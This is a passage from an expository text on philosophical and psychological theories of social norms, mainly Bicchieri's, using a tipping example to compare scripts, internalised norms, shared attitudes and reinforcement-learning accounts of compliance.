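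5. **Script activation.** This brings to mind an outline of how such a meal goes. The customer sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays, tips and leaves, and the waiter has his own part.
6. **Activation of beliefs and preferences.** She now expects that other customers tip and that people think she should. Given those expectations, she prefers to tip.
7. **Norm activation.** The tipping rule now bears on what she does, and at the end of the meal she leaves a few dollars.

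A norm can fail to take effect at any of these steps. Someone who tips at home may leave nothing abroad because she didn't notice a cue, mistook the restaurant for a canteen, or has a script for foreign restaurants that doesn't include a tip. Two people with the same values may also behave differently because they noticed different things. In Bicchieri's view, people don't have a general rule to reciprocate or cooperate that they follow wherever it could apply. If a situation contains too few cues, people will not follow the norm even though it applies.

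Bicchieri calls the strict order an idealisation, since some steps probably overlap and information may flow in both directions. If the driver sees other customers paying before they eat, for example, she may decide she is in a different kind of place.

The order of the last two steps is less clear than the rest. Bicchieri's diagram puts beliefs and preferences before the norm, but she writes that people learn what to expect of one another from an activated norm, which would put the norm first. The order matters to the dispute with Guala because expectations can help to cause the driver's compliance if they come first, but if the norm does, the cue might produce the tip directly and the expectations might be a by-product.

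Bicchieri also uses scripts to fill a gap in the game theory. In her example, a norm-follower with a *k* of 2 should cooperate only if she is more than 71% sure that the other player will, and it is hard to see how she could be so sure of a stranger. Bicchieri answers that the norm-follower gets her initial probability from the script. Once she sees the situation as, for example, the fair division of a sum of money, she expects the other player to see it that way too and to play his part. This explains how strangers can trust each other at all, but not why their trust should be as high as the formula requires.

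### What a customer could do and what she should do

A script contains more than norms. Some of its steps are only what a customer usually does, while others are what people think she should do. An easy way to tell them apart is to imagine her skipping one.

| Step in the restaurant script | If the customer skips it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the menu | She orders her usual, and nobody minds | Could |
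| Orders a dessert | The waiter brings the bill sooner | Could |
| Speaks politely to the waiter | He takes offence, and her friends are embarrassed | Should |
| Pays the bill | The owner may call the police | Should, and the law requires it |
| Leaves a tip | The waiter feels cheated, and her friends think her mean | Should |

A step can be common without being a norm. Nearly every new customer reads the menu, and the waiter would confidently predict it, but he doesn't think she owes it to him, and she doesn't believe he thinks so. Reading the menu involves only an empirical expectation, whereas tipping also involves a normative one. Whether a norm covers an act can also depend on the restaurant. Where nobody expects anything on top of a service charge, the customer could still leave some coins, but no norm requires it.

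Bicchieri suggests that people accept such expectations as legitimate because they tend to treat familiar social situations as if they were natural kinds, such as birds or electrons, with a fixed inner nature. What usually happens in a restaurant then seems to be part of what a restaurant is, and after a while it seems right. A waiter comes to regard the tip as his due. If a customer who is neither foreign nor unhappy with the service leaves nothing, he concludes that she is mean and feels entitled to be angry.

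The idea that what is usual comes to seem right adds something to the definition, which doesn't explain why people care about what others think they ought to do. But familiarity isn't enough, because reading the menu is as familiar a part of the script as tipping, and nobody has come to see it as a duty. Perhaps what is usual comes to seem right mainly when someone else loses out if it isn't done, as the waiter does without a tip. That would fit Bicchieri's view that a convention tends to become a social norm when breaking it hurts other people.

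### Schemata and prototypes

A script is one kind of schema, a general picture that people use to interpret particular cases. Other schemata describe people and roles, such as "waiter". A schema lets people fill in what they can't see. For example, someone who sees a woman leave a shop with a new coat will assume she paid for it. Bicchieri adds that people tend to hold on to a schema until the evidence against it is overwhelming, which is one reason stereotypes last.

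To use a schema, a person first has to decide what kind of thing is in front of her. Psychologists have found that people rarely do this by applying a strict definition. On one theory, they compare the new case with a *prototype*, the most typical member of a category. A typical car has a roof, but people count a convertible as a car because it resembles the prototype in most other ways.

Bicchieri gives a formula for this:

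*probability of choosing a category = similarity to its prototype ÷ total similarity to the prototypes of all candidate categories*

Suppose a café where customers order at the counter and staff bring the food to the table has a similarity of 0.6 to a typical restaurant, 0.5 to a typical fast-food outlet and 0.1 to a dinner at a friend's house. The chance that a customer treats it as a restaurant is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 50%. If putting menus on the tables raises its similarity to a restaurant to 0.9, the chance rises to 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60%. So a small change in the surroundings could make more people tip without changing anyone's opinion of tipping.

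In a rival theory, people compare the new case with examples they remember, and the formula adds up its similarities to all of them. Suppose a customer remembers eight restaurants and two fast-food outlets, and the café resembles each equally. She would have an 80% chance of treating it as a restaurant, while someone who remembers two restaurants and eight fast-food outlets would have a 20% chance. Bicchieri thinks people may use a prototype to classify a situation and then rely more on remembered examples to retrieve the script.

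Neither formula defines which features count towards similarity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any two things share infinitely many properties. A child and his little chair both weigh less than 20 kilos, less than 21 kilos, and so on. Bicchieri replies that a person's background knowledge, her purposes and the setting determine which features matter to her. This is plausible, but it means that nobody can calculate the probabilities without first finding out which features people in that setting notice.

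### How one norm may prime another

Bicchieri and McNally (2018), in *Shrieking Sirens*, argue that schemata form a network, that norms do too, and that activity in one part of the network can spread to another. This idea, called *spreading activation*, comes from a theory of memory that the psychologists Collins and Loftus published in 1975. Thinking of one concept makes closely related concepts easier to recall. For example, people recognise "doctor" as a word faster just after seeing "nurse" than just after seeing "horse".

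If norms are connected in the same way, bringing one to mind should make people more likely to follow others closely linked to it. Bicchieri interprets one of Cialdini and colleagues' littering experiments this way, because people who received a flyer about recycling littered less. She also makes a prediction that she thinks nobody has tested. A norm of reciprocity may be closer in the network to a norm of revenge than to one of charity, even though gratitude and anger feel very different. If so, people who have just watched a film about revenge should be more likely to return a favour.

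On this account, even a breach can bring a norm to mind. In a 1970 study of Christmas charity collections, people gave more after watching someone donate, but also after watching someone openly refuse. Harvey and Enzle found in 1981 that people who had seen somebody break a norm of helping were then more likely to help.

When it isn't clear what the right behaviour is, however, people who see someone refuse to help tend to help less. Bicchieri suggests that they take the refusal as normal, and adds that after several breaches people may stop expecting others to comply. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but together they allow a breach to increase or reduce compliance. A fair test would therefore have to establish beforehand how clear the situation is and how many breaches it takes for people to stop expecting compliance.

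### The same game with different scripts

Bicchieri asks readers to imagine that a woman receives $100 from one colleague and gives $20 of it to another. She is being generous if the $100 was a birthday present, but she may be cheating the second colleague if it was payment for work they did together. The transfers are the same in both cases, but people judge them differently depending on which script they apply.

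Experimental games raise the same problem, because players may not see the game the experimenter meant to design. Henrich and colleagues (2005) compared play across fifteen small-scale societies and found that in many of them it seemed to reflect how people dealt with each other in everyday life. In the ultimatum game, the Au of Papua New Guinea often offered more than half the money, and other players often refused these offers. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger explains in Engineering & Science's *Experimental Economics in the Bush* that an Au who accepts a gift is under an obligation to the giver. Such offers and refusals would make little sense if the players saw the game as bargaining.

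Bicchieri and McNally use Ensminger's games with the Orma, cattle herders in Kenya, to show how players bring a familiar script to an unfamiliar game. Ensminger had studied the Orma for almost 25 years, and she had them play anonymously for real money, with a day's wage at stake. When they played a public goods game, they recognised it as *harambee*, the levy that Kenyan villages raise for shared projects such as a school, and played accordingly. American students have no such levy and might see the same game as an investment or a puzzle. Because the Orma made the comparison themselves, there was no similar group of Orma who played without thinking of harambee, so we can't tell how much it affected their play.

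*The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) describes an experiment with the Maasai that had a comparison group. The experiment studied the effect of *osotua*, a Maasai word that literally means "umbilical cord" and refers to a lasting bond between people who help each other in need. Partners ask only for what they need and give no more than that. The gifts do not create a debt, and it is wrong to speak of "paying" for them.

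Fifty pairs of Maasai men played a trust game in which each man started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give some of his money to the second. Cronk tripled whatever he gave, and the second player could then give back some of his total. Half the pairs received one extra sentence of instructions, which told them that this was an osotua game.

The men who heard the extra sentence gave less. First players gave 30.8% of their money instead of 38.0%, and second players returned 25.5% of what they had instead of 32.5%. First players also expected less back, about 64 shillings instead of 90. Osotua calls for restraint as well as generosity, and neither player had any sign that the other was in need. If the word had only put the men in a friendly mood, they would presumably have given more.

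Without the label, first players who gave more expected more back, as they might with a loan or an investment. With the label, that link was no longer clear, and second players returned a larger share to partners who had given less. This fits a relationship in which gifts depend on need.

The results are suggestive but not strong. First players gave less, although the drop was statistically significant only when Cronk left out five men he had interviewed about osotua beforehand. He also used the label with the second 25 men to arrive each day, which is not quite random assignment. Expectations and behaviour did change together, as Bicchieri's theory requires. But the men heard a plain statement and had time to think about it, so the experiment doesn't show whether they deliberated. Experiments that give the same prisoner's dilemma different names don't show this either, unless the researchers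 also find out how the players decided.

### Can automatic behaviour rest on beliefs?

Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which may become apparent only when something goes wrong. On this view, the driver's belief that other customers tip can explain her tip even if she puts it down without thinking. Suppose a waiter abroad runs after her to return the money because he thinks she forgot it. She realises only then that she had assumed he expected a tip. If she stops tipping there, her earlier tips depended on that belief.

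By David Lewis's standard, a habit that she would drop in this way is under rational control. *The Rules We Live By* adds that people can do the rational thing without doing it because it is rational. A trader on a stock exchange floor who uses the standard hand signals gets her orders filled, even if she has never wondered why everybody uses the same ones.

The argument shows that automatic compliance is consistent with a theory of beliefs and preferences. It doesn't show that people's habits are under this kind of control, and it remains to ask what evidence would count against that claim.

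The clearest evidence that norms work as scripts would be people who keep following a norm after learning that it no longer holds, when they have no other reason to follow it. Bicchieri's examples of automatic behavior come close to this. They include leaving a tip in a foreign country when "we know service is included". These customers may believe that people there tip on top of the service charge, which a researcher could check by asking them. If they don't believe this, the script is running against their beliefs.

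Lewis also said that the person would abandon the habit "at once", which is too strong. Bicchieri says that whenever she drives in England, she has to concentrate for the first few days because keeping to the left feels unnatural, even though she knows the rule and has an excellent reason to follow it. It is more realistic to say that people drop a habit after a while, once they notice that it no longer serves them. A test of this claim would need to specify in advance how long "a while" is, because otherwise a defender could explain away any persistence as a delay.

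A second difficulty is that it's easy to invent a preference that fits what someone did after seeing her do it. Bicchieri therefore insists that researchers measure expectations separately from behaviour. Hypothetical questions are a weak way to measure them. A man who has never considered whether he would tell the truth in a world of liars has to work out an answer on the spot, and his answer may be no more reliable than the bystanders' explanations of why they didn't help. Bicchieri also proposes changing what people expect, which is a better test.

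The theory also needs to specify which cues set off which norms, and Bicchieri herself says its predictive power depends on this. Without that knowledge, the theory can explain too much. In one chapter, a customer abroad leaves no tip even though the bill doesn't include service, and in the next, people abroad tip even though it does. One can attribute the first case to a missing cue and the second to an active script, but only after the event. To predict such behavior, researchers would need to know people's schemata beforehand. Bicchieri and McNally recommend studying which features people regard as typical of a category and how widely a population shares that view.

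Even a correct prediction about cues wouldn't settle whether people deliberate. A jar of coins on a café counter might set off a tipping script, but it is also evidence that other customers tip, which someone deliberating would take into account. The experiments on litter and on quiet behaviour in libraries have the same problem.

### Changing a norm by supplying a new schema

If norms are embedded in schemata, reformers might change a norm by changing the schema. Bicchieri and McNally's example is the Saleema campaign in Sudan, which aims to end female genital cutting. The common word for an uncut girl, *ghalfa*, was an insult that suggested she was unclean or promiscuous. Parents who considered leaving a daughter uncut therefore had only a shameful picture of what she would become. The campaign promoted *saleema*, an Arabic word meaning whole, healthy and unharmed, as the word for an uncut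 girl.

The reasoning is that information about medical risks doesn't change the picture of an uncut woman as shameful. Meeting an uncut woman whom everyone respects may not help much either, because people often treat someone who doesn't fit a stereotype as a special case and keep the stereotype. The new word gives parents another picture. Bicchieri and McNally compare this approach with cognitive therapy, which largely relies on replacing patients' harmful schemata with alternatives.

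The campaign could also have worked in a simpler way. When a family hears its neighbours call uncut girls *saleema*, it learns that some of them no longer condemn such girls. That changes the family's normative expectations, even if its schemata stay the same.

Bicchieri and McNally admit that cases like this do not isolate the effect of schemata. They also softened their claims between drafts. The abstract of the working-paper version of *Shrieking Sirens* (McNally 2015) said the paper would investigate "causal relationships" and that ignoring the cognitive basis of a norm would doom an intervention. The published abstract drops the word "causal" and says that ignoring this basis can make interventions less effective. To test whether the new word *saleema* itself made a difference, a researcher would need to compare communities that received the same health information and held the same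 public discussions, but only some of which heard the word.

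## The rival view that people follow norms for their own sake

Bicchieri's theory implies that the driver at the motorway diner would stop wanting to tip if her expectations about other people changed. On an older view, she would still feel she ought to tip, because people who have learned a norm want to follow it for its own sake, and their expectations of one another matter much less.

### Parsons and internalised norms

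Talcott Parsons wanted to explain how people who each pursue their own satisfaction live together in an orderly way. He argued that society shapes what satisfies them. Parents and others close to a child teach her the values of their society, and these values become part of her personality. Sociologists call this *internalisation*. A woman who has internalised a norm of honesty feels guilty at the thought of lying, so nobody has to threaten her with punishment.

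In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms, Bicchieri, Muldoon and Sontuoso draw three predictions from this theory:

1. Norms change slowly, and only through intensive social contact.
2. People do what they believe they ought to do, and if their beliefs change, their behaviour follows.
3. Someone who has internalised a norm follows it whether or not she expects others to.

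Bicchieri and her co-authors argue that the evidence contradicts the first two. New norms can form quickly among strangers, and old ones can end abruptly. Students who become lecturers soon learn how lecturers are supposed to behave. People's beliefs about honesty, which they typically acquire in childhood, are often unrelated to how honestly they act. Bicchieri and her co-authors conclude that Parsons may have described moral rules, but not social norms in general.

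This evidence weakens the rival view less than it seems to. The new lecturer may have internalised a general rule, such as "do what your job requires", and need only learn the details. People can also fail to act on a sincere belief because something else tempts them more. The same encyclopedia entry cites research on racial prejudice indicating that personal beliefs guide conduct more in lasting relationships than in brief encounters, and most experiments involve only the latter.

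Parsons and Bicchieri disagree most directly over the third prediction. In the 1990s Bicchieri offered her own account of internalisation. Someone who grows up in a small, close-knit group learns to cooperate, perhaps after a few painful lessons, because the others can watch her and retaliate. She then cooperates with new people by default, and stops only if it becomes clear that she usually loses much more than she gains by it. This would explain why the driver tips a stranger even if she doesn't value tipping for itself.

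The account is also partly consistent with Parsons's view, because a default rule that people take with them into new groups looks very much like an internalised norm for a while. The account also fits awkwardly with Bicchieri's own definition, because people stop complying when costs rise, rather than when they lose the expectations that her definition requires.

### Sripada and Stich's model

Sripada and Stich (2012) turned the idea of internalisation into a model of how the mind handles norms in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter first published in 2007. They define a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do that holds independently of any law or institution, a property they call **independent normativity**. The rule against theft has this property because people would still condemn a thief if the law disappeared, whereas a parking regulation has no force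 once the council repeals it. A rule that is independent of institutions could still depend on what people expect of one another.

The model has two innate mechanisms. Suppose a girl grows up in a family that never starts eating until everyone has food.

The *acquisition mechanism* detects signs that a norm exists, works out what the norm requires and passes the result on. The girl notices that her parents wait, and infers that one must wait. The mechanism starts operating early in childhood and runs automatically. People can't switch it off, though Sripada and Stich allow that it may gradually shut down sometime after adolescence.

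The *implementation mechanism* stores the rule in a "norm database" and detects when it applies. At the next meal, the girl wants to wait. If her brother starts early, she is cross with him and wants him to get into trouble. The mechanism produces both a motive to comply and a motive to punish. Sripada and Stich regard both as intrinsic, meaning that people want to comply as an end in itself and want offenders to suffer even without gaining anything by it.

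Sripada and Stich claim that people have an intrinsic motivation to follow norms, in addition to whatever they stand to gain by complying. They don't think that people always comply, or that they comply only for this reason. A diner may feel motivated to follow the tipping norm and still keep her money because she wants the money more.

The division between innate mechanisms and learned content is meant to explain why every known society has norms but the norms differ so much. The Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire displays of fighting spirit. Children also learn local norms early. In the fifteen small-scale societies that Henrich and colleagues compared, much of the variation among adults was already present in nine-year-olds. Children also get angry with people who break rules, although adults seldom teach them to.

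Sripada and Stich don't know which cues children use to recognise that a norm exists. Punishment can't be the only one, because children learn some rules without ever seeing anyone break them. Records of children's misbehaviour in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a nursery class in Poughkeepsie, New York, suggest that much of this learning comes from adults repeatedly telling children what to do.

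It is also unclear how the mind stores norms. People may remember particular examples, such as someone stealing from a church collection plate, and judge a new act by how closely it resembles them. Recent experience would affect which examples come to mind, so the same person might judge the same act differently on different days. This version of the model is close to Bicchieri's account of categories and scripts. A theorist can therefore accept that cues matter while denying that expectations do.

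### Evidence of an intrinsic motive

Sripada and Stich use the motorway tip as evidence too. They take it from a list by the economist Robert Frank that also includes returning a lost wallet full of cash and not littering on a lonely beach. They add that many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even when they know they are anonymous and will play only once. They also cite experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson in which people seemed to help others out of real concern for their welfare. But someone who helps because she cares about the other person isn't following a norm for its own sake, so Batson's results support a different claim.

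The evidence on punishment is stronger. Fehr and Gächter (2002) had 240 people play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money, and every unit invested in a group project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. Each player got 32 units if everyone invested everything, but a player who kept all her money while the others invested all of theirs got 44 units, and the others got 24 each.

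In one version of the game, players could pay 1 unit after each round to take 3 units from another player. The groups changed after each round and everyone stayed anonymous, so a punisher couldn't benefit if the offender behaved better later. Over six rounds, 84.3% of players punished someone at least once, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

In another study, Haidt and colleagues showed people films of someone doing wrong and had them choose between endings. People preferred endings in which the wrongdoer suffered, knew why he was suffering and was publicly humiliated. They rejected one in which he felt remorse and became a better person, so they apparently wanted more than to stop him from doing it again.

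These studies are good evidence that people follow and enforce norms without expecting to gain by it, but much weaker evidence that they would do so regardless of what they expected of others. The driver who leaves a tip presumably believes that other customers tip, and someone who cooperates with a stranger may expect the stranger to cooperate too. Sripada and Stich are arguing against theorists who explain all such conduct by self-interest, which Bicchieri does not do.

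Punishment is more of a problem for Bicchieri's utility function. A player who cares about a norm loses utility when somebody cheats, but paying to punish the cheat costs her another unit without undoing the breach. The formula therefore predicts that nobody in Fehr and Gächter's experiment will punish, unless a further norm requires it. Sripada and Stich's model treats the wish to punish as a normal part of having learned a norm.

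*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) counts a motive as instrumental if the person would stop complying once the reward, punishment or social expectation were removed. By this test, Bicchieri's conditional followers have the same kind of motive as people who merely fear punishment. That seems wrong, because a person can want something for its own sake but only under certain conditions. A man may be loyal to his business partner without hoping to gain from it, and lose all wish to be loyal when he learns that she has been stealing from him.

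Whether a motive is intrinsic is therefore separate from whether it is conditional. Bicchieri's norm-followers who comply because they find other people's expectations legitimate could well have a motive that is both intrinsic and conditional. The real disagreement is whether people would still want to comply without those expectations.

### Can one account absorb the other?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kelly and Davis's work among the intrinsic accounts. In 2018 they compared their approach with Bicchieri's and found the two largely compatible. They call theirs cognitive-evolutionary because it explains norms by the psychological mechanisms people use to learn and follow them and by how norms spread through a culture. They think the most important of these mechanisms are fast, intuitive and unconscious, so they agree with Bicchieri that people mostly comply without deliberating.

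The two theories also treat some cases similarly. Someone who reads about the taboos of a distant society knows the rules but has no wish to follow them or to punish anyone for breaking them. Kelly and Davis would say she has stored the rules outside her norm system, while Bicchieri would say she lacks the conditional preference.

Kelly and Davis think that their approach can incorporate much of Bicchieri's, but that hers covers only a narrow range of norms. Her definition excludes any taboo or moral rule that people would follow regardless of what they expected of others. A general theory of how people acquire and follow norms could cover all of these.

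But a broader theory doesn't necessarily predict behavior better. To include Bicchieri's theory, the cognitive-evolutionary approach would have to explain why motivation depends on expectations for some rules and not for others. Saying that the norm system contains both kinds of rule doesn't explain the difference.

The two sides could also agree that compliance is automatic but disagree about what would stop it. If the automatic process is unaffected by explicit beliefs, the driver will still feel that she should tip after she learns that nobody does. On Bicchieri's view, the driver's habit remains under rational control, so the feeling should fade. Some evidence indicates that people need self-control to break a norm they have internalised, such as keeping promises. This suggests that the automatic tendency to comply is strong, but not that it would persist if their expectations of others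 changed.

### Norms as shared attitudes

Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood mainly ask what a norm is, and they allow that people may follow norms for their own sake or for some further reason. They define a norm by attitudes that members of a group share and know they share. These include believing that one ought to follow a principle, expecting others to follow it, resenting people who break it, and being disposed to any of these.

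Southwood and Eriksson (2011) argue in *Norms and Conventions* that wanting to follow a rule isn't enough, using an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A chess player who accepts the rules moves her queen the way other players do, but she also objects if her opponent moves his wrongly, and admits that he would be entitled to object if she did the same.

Southwood and Eriksson also argue that a conditional desire is not the same as accepting a rule. A lesbian who hides her sexuality may want to come out if other lesbians do, without thinking that any of them must. They cite Bicchieri as equating the two, but the example doesn't quite fit her definition of a social norm. The woman's desire depends only on what others do, while Bicchieri also requires that people's preferences depend on what others think they ought to do.

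Brennan and his co-authors also deny that people must comply with a norm for it to exist. Gaus (2014), reviewing their 2013 book *Explaining Norms*, describes their example of an imaginary country where everyone thinks it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools. All the swimmers know that the others agree, and they feel guilty when they do it themselves. Yet they all do it, and each mistakenly believes that the others don't. The philosophers think this country plainly has a norm, even though nobody follows it.

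Bicchieri agrees that a norm can exist without compliance, but the swimming pool example raises a different problem for her account. The swimmers have the right expectations and urinate anyway. If their behavior shows what they prefer, all things considered, they aren't conditional followers, and on her account there is no social norm. She could answer that they act against their preference in a moment of weakness, but it would be strange for an entire country to do so every time.

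Gaus is unimpressed by such examples. He doubts that the best theory for explaining behaviour has to match every use of the English word "norm", and he thinks a theory that makes surprising, correct predictions is worth having even if it misclassifies a case set in an imaginary country.

Brennan and his co-authors are closer to Bicchieri's view on *social* norms in particular. Their favourite example is the custom among Oxford dons of passing the port to the left. The dons think they should do this at least partly because it is "the done thing" at Oxford. If a don learned that nobody had passed the port to the left for years, he would lose much of his reason for thinking he should. So on this account a social norm can exist without compliance, but it might not last long once everyone knew that nobody was complying.

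Moral norms differ in that people's reasons for accepting them don't depend on what anyone does. Brennan and his co-authors also hold that following a norm means acting on it because the group accepts it. Gaus points out that people who sincerely hold a moral view therefore can't coherently follow the corresponding norm. A woman who thinks killing is wrong refrains because killing is wrong, whatever her neighbours accept. Gaus takes this as a sign that the analysis is mistaken. The example at least shows that "following a rule for its own sake" is ambiguous, because she may care about the potential victim and not about the rule.

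Gaus agrees with Brennan and his co-authors that many norms make people accountable to one another, but he doesn't see how this accountability follows from their definition. He writes that he disapproves of eating sushi but doesn't hold people who like it accountable. More recently, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) propose basing social norms on how people communicate, instead of on their attitudes or what they usually do.

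### Personal norms and Bicchieri's reply

The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepts more of Bicchieri's theory than these critics do. In *Emotions, norms, and the genealogy of fairness* (2010), he agrees that norms, including a norm of equal division, help explain how people play the ultimatum game. But he thinks that at least some people want to divide the money equally even when they don't expect others to. If so, their expectations can't be what sustains the norm, and Nichols considers whether people's natural tendency to envy might help sustain it.

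Such people have what Bicchieri calls a *personal norm*, a rule they are committed to regardless of what others do or expect. In *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* (2010), Bicchieri responded to commentators including Nichols and the economist Herbert Gintis, and discussed how social and personal norms are related. Her definition of a social norm can accommodate Nichols's claim, since it requires only that enough people follow the norm conditionally, and the rest may have personal norms. Gaus notes that she regards most moral norms as personal ones. She and Nichols can therefore agree about the categories while disagreeing about how many people belong in each.

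Bicchieri doubts that personal norms predict conduct well. In *The Rules We Live By*, she writes that knowing that someone condemns corruption probably wouldn't let us predict whether he would bribe an official. She thinks we would predict better if we also knew which cues were present. She goes further in her profile on the online teaching platform Coursera, where she reports that most participants in her experiments had conditional preferences, then suggests that there are no stable dispositions or unconditional preferences to be fair or to cooperate. That doesn't follow, because a result about most people doesn't rule out the minority Nichols has in mind. It also conflicts with her remark that a few "angels" and "devils" ignore expectations altogether.

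### Where the predictions differ

Under both views, people will sometimes comply when they are anonymous and nobody can punish them, so experiments that only remove selfish reasons to comply can't show which view is right. To test the views against each other, researchers have to change what people expect of one another.

| What changes | If compliance is conditional | If people follow the norm for its own sake |
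|---|---|---|
| A person learns that most others no longer comply | She complies less | She complies about as much as before |
| She learns that others still comply but no longer think anyone ought to | She complies less | She complies about as much as before |
| She moves to a group with different norms | She adapts once she knows what people there do and expect | She keeps to her old norms for a long time, especially if she moves as an adult |

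The second row matters because a norm may itself contain a condition. Bicchieri's formula treats the norm in the prisoner's dilemma as "cooperate if the other player cooperates". Someone who follows that rule for its own sake will stop cooperating when others stop, and so will someone whose preference is conditional. But the first person has no reason to care whether others think she ought to cooperate. Changing only normative expectations would therefore distinguish the two.

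The attitude-based account's clearest prediction is about guilt and blame. If the swimmers discovered that everyone urinates in the pool, they could still condemn it and feel guilty about it as long as they thought it wrong. Bicchieri would expect their guilt to fade, as it does for the man in her example who has been lied to so often that he finds other people's demands for honesty unreasonable.

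The results may well be mixed. The review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of regular handwashing, which some people in a group may do regardless of what the others do, and others only because of what they expect of one another. Suppose that 80% of people follow a norm, and that this falls to 30% after researchers tell them that others neither comply nor think anyone should. Expectations would then explain why 50% of people had complied. The remaining 30% might be following the norm for its own sake, but they might also have disbelieved the researchers or carried on out of habit.

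## Rival views: learned habit, and no single mechanism

Someone who keeps complying out of habit doesn't fit either of the theories compared so far. She may have no particular expectations of other people and no commitment to the norm, and just repeat what has worked before. Researchers who study learning have made this idea precise by distinguishing habit from planning.

### Planning and habit

*Reinforcement learning* is the study of how people, animals and computer programs can use rewards and penalties to learn which actions to choose. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* describes two ways of doing this. In *model-based* learning, or planning, the learner uses knowledge of how the world works to predict the result of each action. A hungry mouse might work out a route through a maze to the room with the tastiest cheese. In *model-free* learning, which many researchers identify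 with habit, the learner stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that have followed it. The mouse turns left because turning left has usually led to cheese, and it doesn't need to know what is round the corner.

Planning takes more time and effort than looking up a stored value, but a planner can respond to new information at once. A stored value changes only with further experience, so it goes out of date. Experimenters can distinguish planning from the use of stored values by training an animal to do something for a reward and then making the reward worthless. Animals that have had a lot of training keep doing it anyway, according to *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*.

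In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), Cushman applied the same division to morality. A planner avoids hurting people because she foresees the harm. Someone who has attached a negative value to the act itself will dislike doing it even when she knows it is harmless. In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and three colleagues asked people to pretend to carry out violent acts, such as firing a gun that didn't work. The participants showed more physical signs of stress than when they watched someone else do the same thing.

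People may learn to follow norms in this way too. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* attributes compliance in early childhood to the same general learning processes that teach a child to reach for a toy. A child who gives things to people often gets a hug, and she can also learn by watching another child get a hug for giving something away. If this account is right, a child can comply with a norm of sharing before she knows the norm exists.

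### What a norm might change

In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) use reinforcement learning to compare explanations of why people comply with norms. They define compliance as any behaviour that a norm prescribes, whatever the psychology behind it, and ask which part of a person's decision-making the norm has altered.

A decision, on this approach, has several parts. The driver at the motorway diner is in a certain situation and has certain options. She has beliefs about what each option may lead to, and she finds some results more rewarding than others. If she plans, she multiplies the reward of each possible result by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If she acts from habit, she relies on stored values. A norm could affect any of these parts, and the main explanations of compliance differ over which one it is:

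| Explanation | What the norm changes | Why the driver tips |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Her predictions | She expects a scene if she leaves nothing |
| Concern for equal outcomes | How rewarding she finds each outcome | She dislikes doing well out of a badly paid waiter |
| Intrinsic motivation, as in Sripada and Stich's model | How rewarding she finds compliance itself | She wants to do what one must do |
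| Learned habit | The stored value of the action | Tipping has usually gone well |
| Limits on what people consider | The options that come to mind | It doesn't occur to her to leave nothing |

Bicchieri's theory is mainly about rewards, because it holds that a norm makes a breach less rewarding for someone who has the right expectations of other people. For those who comply out of fear, the norm changes their predictions instead. Script theory adds a claim about how the driver first classifies her situation.

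In reinforcement learning, behaviour that responds to current beliefs normally comes from planning, and behaviour that needs no calculation normally comes from stored values. Bicchieri's view is unusual because it holds that compliance is usually automatic and also depends on current expectations. Compliance would therefore need to be as fast as a habit and as flexible as a plan.

Behaviour can be planned and still look like a habit. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman studied two habit-like patterns of behaviour. Stored values best explained one, while the other fitted better with people planning which sequence of actions to start. Someone who chooses a whole sequence for its outcome can then carry out the steps without evaluating each one. A restaurant script could work this way, with the driver deciding to have a meal and tipping as the last step. She would stop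 tipping once she had a reason to revise the sequence.

### A tipper moves abroad

Suppose the driver moves to a country where nobody tips and no waiter expects it. Giving a tip lowers her satisfaction by 1 unit. At home the waiter's thanks raised it by 5, so tipping has a stored value of 4, while leaving nothing has a stored value of 0. Abroad, the waiter only looks puzzled, so each tip leaves her 1 unit worse off.

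A planner who hears about the local custom before her first meal can see that a tip will cost her 1 unit and bring her nothing, so she keeps her money from the start.

A driver who acts purely on stored values may hear the same news and believe it, but she will still tip, because only experience changes the values. After each meal she updates the value of tipping by a standard rule:

*new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)*

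With a learning rate of 0.2, the value falls from 4 to 3 after her first tip, to 2.2 after the second and to 1.56 after the third. It drops below zero after the eighth, so she stops tipping at the ninth meal. With a learning rate of 0.1, she would tip at sixteen meals before stopping.

She could even go on tipping indefinitely. Suppose that at home she once left no tip and the waiter shouted at her, giving that action a stored value of −2. A tip abroad never brings her anything worse than −1, so the value of tipping will never fall as low as −2. If she always chooses the action with the higher value, she will always tip. She would find out that leaving no tip abroad is harmless only if she failed to tip by accident a few times, for instance because she forgot her wallet.

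If the driver is following a script in Bicchieri's sense, she may tip at her first meal because nobody has told her about the local custom, but she should stop once she learns that people here neither tip nor think she should. She may still tip by mistake once or twice, even if her habit is under rational control in David Lewis's sense. But one clear fact about what other people do and expect should end her wish to tip, while the driver with the stored value needs a run of disappointing results.

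If the driver kept tipping for months, that wouldn't prove she was acting on a stored value. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, the philosophers Westra and Andrews use Bicchieri's notion of a reference network to explain why immigrants may keep the norms of their native country. They may care more about what people there think than about what their new neighbours do. If the driver tips when friends from home are visiting but not when she eats alone, her expectations probably explain the tipping.

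The experiments in *Learning how to behave* (2021) put people in a similar position. Participants got used to one norm and then encountered another. They adapted in every case except one, which involved a norm of actively harming others. They also learned faster from what others did than from what others failed to do. If the same is true of tipping, people should adapt more slowly when they move to a country where nobody tips than to one where everybody does. But the participants learned both norms by experience, so either new stored values or new expectations could explain why they adapted. A sharper test would be to tell people that the norm had changed before they experienced the new one.

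### Options that never come to mind

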